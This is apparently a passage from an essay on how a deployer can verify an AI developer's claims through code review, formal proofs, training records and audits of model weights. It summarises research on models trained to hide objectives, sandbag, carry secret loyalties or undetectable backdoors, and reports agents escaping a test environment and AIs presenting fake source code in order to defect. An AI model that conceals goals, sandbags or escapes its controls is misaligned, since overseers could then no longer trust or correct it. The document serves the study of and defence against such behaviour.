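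More reviewers would catch more flaws. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting a given flaw, ten reviewers would all miss it less than 2% of the time. Some flaws are harder to spot than others, though, so the hardest would escape more often than that. The flaws in the study were also of common types, and a developer with something to hide would make it harder to find.

Testing means running the code and comparing the results with what should happen. It can expose errors in parts nobody thought to read, but only for the inputs the tester tries. Suppose the logging code stores prompts from just one account, which it recognises by a 64-bit number. A tester who tried a million account numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. A reader who reached the right line would immediately notice the odd check for a single account.

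Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and can cover all inputs at once. One common kind marks the prompt as sensitive and traces every path by which it could reach a file or a network connection. Rice's theorem implies that any such tool must sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a real leak or fail to answer. A deployer that distrusts the developer should prefer a tool that errs towards false alarms, because its clean reports are stronger evidence that there is no leak. Some programming languages, such as Rust, have a check of this kind built in. The Rust compiler rejects programs that might access memory improperly, except in passages the programmer has marked "unsafe", which a reader can search for.

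Less cautious tools are bad at finding deliberately hidden flaws. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* recounts how a new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and secretly added a vulnerability that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. Researchers who studied the incident concluded that conventional analysis would probably have missed it. Digital signatures would not have helped either, because the code came from the maintainer.

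### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification, the strongest method, proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, which is the core program that keeps other programs on a machine apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything forbidden by the specification, which sets out what the kernel may do in response to each request from another program. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144, mostly simple slips. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building tools.

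In the proof, the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer depended on the compiler being correct.

Errors turn up in these trusted parts. AI agents recently wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing the program with many unusual inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch between the logical definition of one of Lean's text-handling functions and the compiled code that ran. The security firm used this mismatch to get a nonsensical proof of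 the theorem marked as correct.

The proof checker is also a program, so it can contain errors. Tristan Stérin, a computer scientist, had Claude Opus 4.6 search for errors in proof checkers, and the model found seven soundness errors in Rocq, a leading proof checker. Each could make Rocq accept a proof of a false statement. The errors were in the program, not in the logic behind it, and Rocq's developers fixed them. An AI developer would be very unlikely to hit such an error by accident, but a dishonest one could search for an error and build a false proof around it.

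The usual defence against a bug in a proof checker is to run a second, independently written checker, which is unlikely to have the same bug. This defence can fail even when the checkers share no bug. In July 2026, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, passed both Lean's own checker and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs, and the release notes from Lean (2026) confirm that a single proof could exploit both.

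### The specification gap

A proof establishes only that code meets its specification. Two cryptocurrency disasters illustrate the difference between code that fails its specification and code that meets a specification with an important requirement missing.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. When a member withdrew money, the program sent it before reducing the member's recorded balance. In 2016 an attacker wrote a receiving program that started another withdrawal each time it received a payment. Since the balance hadn't changed yet, the fund paid again, and the attacker drained about $50 million. Trying to prove that the program met its specification would have exposed the bug if the specification had included the rule that nobody can withdraw more than their balance. Ethereum's users later changed the blockchain's history to return the money,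 so the code did not determine the final outcome.

The cryptocurrency system Terra collapsed in 2022 even though its code worked as intended. Its currency UST was meant to stay at one dollar because anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA, which the system created on demand. When confidence fell, holders rushed to exchange their UST. The system created more LUNA to pay them, which lowered LUNA's price, so each further exchange required even more of it. The two currencies lost about $45 billion in value in under a week. A proof that the exchange code was correct would have remained valid throughout the crash, but the code could not guarantee that people would want LUNA.

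The promise about prompts has the same weakness. A developer could prove that its logging code deletes every prompt within a minute, while a separate backup program copies the whole disk every 30 seconds. Or the specification might forbid the code to write prompts anywhere but not cover timing, even though an outsider can sometimes infer secret data from how long a computation takes. The deployer therefore needs to read the specification at least as carefully as the code. The specification is usually shorter, but no tool can identify the requirements the deployer forgot to include.

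### AI reviewers

AI has greatly reduced the effort of reading code and proving things about it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic says the model criticised its own reports and removed duplicates, and human researchers then validated each flaw in the first round. That validation makes the figure of 500 credible, but nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so the result can't be compared with the 2013 study of human reviewers, in which the researchers knew the number of flaws in advance.

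One company's experience suggests that AI review still misses bugs that a proof exposes. Category Labs, which builds blockchain software, set out to prove that any transaction its network accepts can pay its fee when it runs. The hard part was an exception that lets some users spend money the system normally holds in reserve. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the proofs exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, missed in review. One of the proofs took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less helpful. It covered a mathematical model of the design, not the finished code.

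AI systems can now write many such proofs themselves. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, asked the model to prove 260 intermediate results from an existing proof about the longest time that a very small kind of program can run before stopping. It proved 258 with no human help beyond the prompt, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. Humans had already worked out which statements to prove, which is a large part of the work. Still, if a proof on the scale of seL4's takes weeks instead of decades of labour, a deployer can reasonably ask a developer for one.

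Disclosure is more valuable to an honest reader when code takes less effort to read. In the trust game, the rate of cheating fell in proportion as inspection took less effort. However, hostile readers get the same tools. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

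Who reads the code first matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws and each reader has the same independent chance of finding any given one. An honest reviewer reads the code, the developer fixes whatever the reviewer finds, and then an attacker reads the revised code.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws left after the honest review | Flaws the attacker then finds |
|---|---|---|
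| 10% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If friendly reviewers read the code first and the developer fixes the flaws they find, better reading tools at first make disclosure more dangerous and later make it safer. If an attacker reads first, better tools only do harm. With tools that find 90% of flaws, the attacker finds 18 flaws on average if it reads first, but 1.8 if it reads after the fixes. A developer should therefore have friendly reviewers read the code, and fix what they find, before showing it more widely. The model makes the generous assumption that the developer wants to fix the flaws. A dishonest developer could use the same AI reviewers to check that nobody will notice a flaw it planted.

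### Source code in court: TrueAllele

US courts have argued for years over whether people affected by a program need to read its code or only test it. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, analyses samples that contain several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the sample is if a suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the software's reliability, and the trial judge refused.

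Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and wrote TrueAllele, said that competitors could profit from the code and that nobody needed it. The method was public, anyone could test the program, and there were more than 30 validation studies. The code had about 170,000 dense lines. Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey sided with Pickett. It objected that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Only seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. Upturn, a group that advised the court, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study. The court ordered disclosure of the code, design documents,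 bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Pickett's expert had said that looking at the code would not be enough and had insisted on being able to compile and run the program.

The New Jersey court's best example was FST, New York City's DNA program. After a judge ordered the city to disclose FST's code, a defence expert found that the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculation when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The published studies contained no sign of this, and the program's users saw none. The court said that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result. The city had used the program in thousands of cases before abandoning it.

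John Buckleton, who created the rival program STRmix, and colleagues support testing and called the FST routine minor and largely innocuous. They argued that testing normally reveals odd behaviour first and that someone then finds the cause in the code, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. FST is a poor example for them, because by their own account they "rediscovered" the routine by testing after others had found it in the code. STRmix is a better example, because the New Jersey court conceded that testing had detected its errors before anyone examined the code.

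Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code* reports that the trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021 and that a request for permission to appeal followed three weeks later. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania had also ordered disclosure that February, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), although Cybergenetics had said it was unwilling to hand over the code. Most judges have refused such requests. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) gives Cybergenetics' own count of 20 failed attempts to get the code, and a Georgia court refused another request in February 2026.

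The most important recent ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, also went against disclosure. Writing for a federal appeals court, Bove (2026) held that TrueAllele's results were admissible without the source code because the defence could test the program. The defence had access to the algorithm, a log of code changes, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles. A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. But the defence had not linked that average to any actual flaw in the program, even though its experts had seen the code in another case.

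Perlin writes in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that the reviewers had seen the program's code for a week. At Perlin's estimate of ten lines an hour, a reviewer could read 400 lines in a 40-hour week, or about 0.2% of the program.

The court also relied on a comparison with five other programs, which it said had given results similar to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion. In Perlin's table, those results range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five implicated the defendant, but the highest is about ten billion times the lowest, so the comparison supports the claim that the defendant's DNA was on the gun much better than it supports TrueAllele's number.

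The two appeals courts applied different legal standards. The New Jersey court had to consider whether computer scientists, among others, accepted the software as reliable, while the federal court asked mainly whether the method could be tested. Laboratories can test TrueAllele on mixtures of DNA from known people, which is a good way to find honest mistakes. A deployer has more reason than either court to want the code, because such tests are unlikely to reveal behaviour that a developer has hidden behind a rare input.

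### Is source code necessary or sufficient?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that seeing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated decision-maker to account. It is not sufficient because few people can understand the code, experts miss things, and the code alone may not explain a decision that also depended on data or random numbers. A reader may not know whether the disclosed code is the code in use, a problem British inspectors of Huawei's network equipment faced too. Disclosure can also do harm. If a tax authority publishes its rules for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats can use them to avoid audits, and a developer that publishes its misuse filters similarly risks helping people evade them.

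The claim that source code is not necessary relies on cryptography. A decision-maker can publish a sealed commitment to its rules before using them, then later supply a zero-knowledge proof that a particular decision followed those rules, without revealing them. Someone refused a loan could then confirm that the lender had not invented a special rule for them. Kroll and colleagues also wanted systems to be designed from the start to allow such checks, which is sensible given Rice's theorem.

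FST only partly supports the first half of the argument. Its code was hard to read and disclosure came after thousands of prosecutions, but one expert with access did find the undisclosed routine. FST is a harder case for the second half. If New York City had published a sealed commitment to FST and proved that every result came from the committed program, every proof would have been valid, because the undisclosed routine was part of that program. A cryptographic proof that FST used all the DNA data would have failed, but someone would first have had to think to ask for it.

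A deployer does not need the source code if it can state in advance exactly what it wants to know, such as whether the developer applies the same filter to every customer. Otherwise, reading the code is one of the few ways for the deployer to learn what to ask.

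## What training code and weights reveal about a trained model

Reading source code is a fairly good way to learn what filters and logging code do, because their text determines their behavior, but it is a poor way to learn how the model itself behaves. A competent programmer can write the code to run a language model in under a thousand lines. This code splits the user's text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, repeatedly multiplies those lists by the weights, and computes a probability for each possible next piece. It would be almost the same whether or not the model was honest, biased or good at chemistry.

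The same code can apply opposite policies depending on its weights. Suppose a lending program multiplies an applicant's income by one weight and their debt by another, adds the results, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. With weights of 1 and −2, it approves people whose income is more than twice their debt; with weights of −1 and 2, it approves people whose income is less than twice their debt. A reader can work out either policy from the two weights. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released for download, has about 70 billion weights, and reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years.

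In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The same code can run all 56, although some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) says that people can infer what scripts, prompts and settings do by inspecting them, but cannot do this with learned weights. Inspection fails for weights because there are far too many possible inputs to try, and nobody can yet summarise billions of multiplications as a rule that a deployer could read. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because the network does a fixed number of calculations for each piece of text and always stops.

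Training code is more informative than the code that runs the model, because it shows what the developer rewarded and what it filtered out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer that trained a system on the judgments of an unrepresentative group. An auditor who knows this can test for that group's biases. But training code only describes a procedure. A deployer that receives the code and a set of weights still has to determine whether that procedure produced those weights and how a model with those weights will behave.

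### Did this code and data produce these weights?

A hash identifies a file but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, does not show how the developer made it. If a developer trained a model exactly as documented and then trained it further to favour the developer's own products, the final file would still have a valid hash.

A sceptic can check ordinary software by compiling the source code again and comparing the result with the published program. Retraining a model rarely gives the same weights, partly because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. Thousands of processors training a model together combine their results in a different order each time, and the differences grow because each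 training step builds on the last. Training also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, although a developer can record these. A mismatch between retrained and published weights is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and few outsiders could pay for the retraining.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a check that needs less computation. The developer keeps the training data, copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and a list of the examples used between one copy and the next. A checker repeats the training for a few intervals of its choice and sees whether the resulting weights are close to the next saved copy. The checker has to accept a near match because rounding can change the result slightly.

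Suppose a developer saves a 70-billion-weight model 1,000 times during training. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes up 140 gigabytes and the full record 140 terabytes. Rerunning ten of the intervals between saves takes about 1% of the original training compute. Ten intervals chosen at random have about a 65% chance of including at least one falsified interval if the developer falsified 100, but only a 1% chance if it falsified one.

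The early schemes were not secure. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that a cheat could forge records that passed the check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) responded with tests that take little compute and can be run on every interval, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights or error rate, and reserved retraining for a few suspicious intervals. The combination handled all the attacks published by then. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem.

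Proof-of-learning was meant to show that someone had done the work of training a model, so a record counted as a forgery only if producing it took less computation than honest training. A developer hiding a backdoor might do all of that work and more, in which case its record would not count as a forgery. The list of training data is the most useful part of the record for a deployer, who can search it for anything suspicious.

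A zero-knowledge proof of training would go further. The developer would publish a sealed commitment to its data, then prove that running the stated training program on that data produces the model's weights. A checker could verify the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, note that producing such a proof takes the developer considerably more work than the training itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing, and expects that group to need between 18 months and four years of research, then about four more years to become widely used. Even a valid proof would show only that the developer used the data it committed to, which could still be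 full of planted examples.

### Fully open models

Some developers publish nearly everything. The best-known recent examples, both released in 2025, are OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. Their developers released the final weights, weights from earlier stages of training, the training code, and the training data or the means to rebuild it.

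An outsider can search the published training data for planted examples, private information, or questions from a benchmark on which the model scored well. The published copies of the model saved during training also allow spot checks like those in proof-of-learning. An outsider with enough computing power can train one copy on the published data and see whether the result resembles the next copy. Unless someone checks every stage, users must still partly trust the developer's claim that it published all the training data.

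Outsiders can find things that a dataset's creators missed. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples that developers had used to train image generators. Researchers would have been very unlikely to find this by examining the generators' weights.

An open system can still be too large to read. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, and found that the projects and their dependencies contained about 392 million lines of code. A deployer that insists on a fully open model also has to give up the strongest commercial ones.

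### An auditing game with a hidden objective

Suppose the deployer accepts the weights as genuine and wants to know how the model will behave. The best-known test of whether auditors can find this out is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and challenged four teams to discover it.

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues gave their model the objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents about some 50 supposed flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate or for answers that end with film recommendations. Then they trained it to exploit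 the flaws, and finally to hide the objective from anyone who asked.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, and they had behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data. But the fourth team lacked both the data and the weights, so this four-team game cannot show how much each contributed.

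Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes the same game with an AI agent as auditor. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were again key to success. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

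Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. Their version revealed its objective less often than the original did, and almost never under questioning, even when the questioner already knew the objective. However, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited various flaws, from the film recommendations to needless decimal places. This is encouraging because they used an interpretability tool that nobody had adapted to this model. But they knew what they were looking for, and they did not test whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the pattern.

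### Success rates on other hidden behaviours

A test with one secret in one model is a narrow basis for judging audits. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate their 56 models. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and could submit ten guesses about each target's hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the target normally, and it usually had one extra tool.

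| Extra tool | How often the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
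| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but slightly lowered it on targets with stronger concealment training. The honesty adjustment did the most harm. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

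Access to the weights is still useful to a deployer. Anyone who has them can also use every tool that works by querying the model, including ones that many commercial chat services don't allow, such as plain text completion. AuditBench measured how much today's interpretability tools help one fairly weak agent, and it didn't give that agent the training data, which the winning teams in the original game had relied on heavily.

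Every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to conceal a dangerous ability. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours with the models and their internals, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and classified all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

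When an audit is meant to back a developer's promise, false alarms matter as much as missed cheating. In the trust game, a deployer that adopts a system only if it passes the audit rewards honest developers, because most honest systems pass. In the first phase of this audit, every harmless model failed, so a developer would have gained nothing by being honest.

Audits work much better on models that don't hide their misbehaviour. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work without concealing it, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. A human auditor, helped by an agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor found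 clear evidence against the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations among the thousands produced. This audit used only the models' behaviour. A deployer that runs similar tests and reads the transcripts can reasonably expect to catch crude misbehaviour.

### Hidden loyalties and the value of training data

A deployer of an open-weight model might worry that it secretly serves someone else. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested whether auditors could detect such a loyalty. The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician in certain harmful conversations and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it.

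Auditors limited to queries found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when Lamerton and Roger also told them what kind of conversation would activate it. When they instead knew which politician the model favoured, their best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many techniques failed every time. Auditors who knew both the politician and the kind of conversation observed the behaviour more often, but in these tests one of the models not trained to be loyal also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so such answers were weak evidence of a secret loyalty.

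Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although more of its alarms were false at that level. If one conversation in 32 is planted, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one. At one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and the monitor would have to read the whole dataset.

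Most open-weight models come without their training data, so a deployer can study the weights but cannot run the check that worked best in this experiment or the searches that helped the winning teams in the auditing game.

### How the case for white-box access has fared

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to both the training code and the weights. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can show that a model has none. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove.

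Internal access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers that don't seem to pander. With internal access, the auditor can test whether anything in the model's activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If nothing does, the model is much less likely to treat them differently, though a weak test could miss a distinction that the model makes.

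Casper and colleagues argued separately for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's test results. They were responding in part to Google, which had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing by query. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out its advantages: auditors can use the same method on any kind of model, the developer exposes less, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage holds only if the developer gives auditors the same system it gives customers.

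*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much extra access helps with different auditing tasks. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries helped much more than internal access, because the answer depends only on the model's outputs. In another test, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a small model's answer to one query with its answer to another. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers could do no better than chance, however many queries it made. This is an example of the theorem by Duclaux and colleagues that transparency has no effect if someone can cheat without changing anything visible. Internal access raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

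The third task was to recognise when a language model gave a false answer although it could give the correct one. With 3,000 example conversations but no internal access, the auditor's detector scored 0.90. With 100 conversations and one layer of the model's internal activity, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer it scored 0.98. Adding more layers barely improved the score. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights might therefore agree to share one layer's activity, which would weaken this kind of audit only slightly. However, the detectors generalised poorly. With full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of falsehood that were not in their training data.

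Developers have granted little of the access that Casper and colleagues asked for. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often still get only black-box access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals, source code and training data as very limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

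### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with access to the complete weights and training data.

The full-access version of the theorem applies only to classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained with particular simple methods. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods, so it does not establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. Backdoors made by careless attackers may also be easy to find. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee, so a deployer cannot treat a clean report as proof that no backdoor exists, whatever tools the inspector used.

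*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. An attacker can plant such a backdoor only if the model can learn a rule for recognising the trigger through ordinary training on examples. A defender's model can then learn the same rule from a similar number of examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

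But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a deployer that does not suspect a backdoor will not have any. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who can alter the weights directly or control the randomness of training. It therefore protects better against an outsider who poisons a developer's training data than against a dishonest developer.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer that chooses the random numbers used in training could plant a backdoor even while running the agreed program on the agreed data. A proof of training would therefore have to cover these numbers too. The deployer could supply them, the developer could prove that it had drawn them fairly, or several independent parties could generate them together.

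A deployer might instead try to remove any backdoor without checking whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for some tasks whose correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern, such as a linear function, but few uses of language models are that simple. In the earlier paper, Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input. This can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, but a developer that knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it.

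The sandbagging game is evidence that sandbagging can be easier to remove than to detect. When Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on one correct answer to a question from the test, every one of them returned to full performance. The same training also improved some harmless models, so it was an unreliable way to identify the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues caution that their artificial sandbaggers may have been unusually easy to fix.

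Further training does not remove every hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose work Lamerton and Roger summarise, trained language models with backdoors that survived standard safety training, and found that training against the bad behaviour could hide it rather than remove it. The sandbagging models recovered after training on the task they were failing, but a deployer can arrange this only if it knows which tasks to worry about. Extra training also changes the weights, so the developer's earlier test results no longer exactly describe the model the deployer is using.

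## Showing that the inspected system is the one running

A deployer that reads a developer's code and audits its weights learns only about the copy that the developer handed over. In a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an essay on how AI systems might use cryptography to cooperate, Nisan Stiennon described how an AI could write DupocBot, show it to another AI as its own source code, win the other's cooperation and then defect. The theorems about DupocBot would still hold, but they wouldn't apply to the AI because it never runs DupocBot.

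This trick is impossible in a program equilibrium because the rules of the game ensure that the program each player submits is the one that plays, but no such rule binds a developer. In the trust game, the developer could show the deployer a program that honours the terms and run another that exploits the deployer. The deployer would therefore decline to adopt, however well it can read code.

Stiennon suggested that an AI could show that the inspected system is the one running by using secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments), secure boot (which lets a machine start only approved software), and audits of chip factories.

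### Building the system together

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early digital money design, proposed a different answer, "secure joint construction". Two AIs negotiate a single program to decide for both of them. They build a new machine to run it, each watching the other's work. They then transfer all their resources to the machine and shut down, so neither has to believe the other's description of its own code.

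Dai also described this as a game. Each player sends a program to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player may then hand its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Suppose both players send the same program, which cooperates if both have handed over their resources and defects otherwise. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, both players get 2 if they both hand over their resources. A player that holds back its resources faces a machine that defects, so it gets at most 0.

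The argument depends mainly on the construction service, and Dai acknowledged having assumed the necessary technology. Critics also objected that one party could secretly keep some resources, or build a second machine that works against the first. Trusting the joint machine may also bring back the original problem, since each side still has to read a program and decide whether it is safe. Proving that no other program is running is also much harder than proving that the agreed one is. One participant suggested making the other side solve puzzles that use up its spare computing power, but this works only if the side setting the puzzles knows exactly how much computing power the other has.

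Companies can copy a weaker form of the scheme. They can agree on a program, each build it from the same source code, and compare the results. The developer then gives the program the key to its weights, rather than all its resources, and the deployer gives it its data. Neither hands anything over until the hardware has shown that the agreed program is running. A second, secret program is much less useful because it has neither the key nor the data. But the developer still has its own copy of the weights and can run a different system for any customer that doesn't check.

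### From source code to a running program

Suppose the developer has promised not to store prompts, and the deployer has read the code that handles them and found nothing wrong. Six links connect that code to the program on the developer's servers.

1. Source code: the deployer keeps a copy of exactly the text it read.
2. Reproducible build: a compiler translates the text into a file that a processor can run. Anyone who repeats a reproducible build gets an identical file, so the deployer can make its own.
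3. Hash: the two sides compare the hashes of their files instead of the whole files.
4. Signature: the developer signs the hash with a secret key, so it cannot later deny having released that version.
5. Public log: the developer enters the signed hash in a list that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit.
6. Loaded program: the server's hardware reports the hash of the program it has loaded, and the deployer looks for that hash in the log.

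Ordinary software often fails at the second link. Build tools may record the time of the build or the folder where it took place, so two honest builds of the same code can differ. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a guide to running models in protected environments, lists three steps that usually need to be made reproducible: compiling the program, packing it into a container with the other software it needs, and packing the container into an image for the protected environment. If a build isn't reproducible, the parties can use tools that compare the finished program with its source code, or rely on a third party that has checked it. If one side simply builds the program alone, the other cannot know what that side added.

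The public log stops a developer from secretly singling out one customer. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, describes a provider that sends one user's requests to a doctored version of its service that forwards the user's messages to someone else. The provider signs this version and presents it as a security update, and the user notices nothing because the answers are the same. If the user's software rejects any version missing from the log, the provider has to publish the doctored version's hash there, where an auditor can find it.

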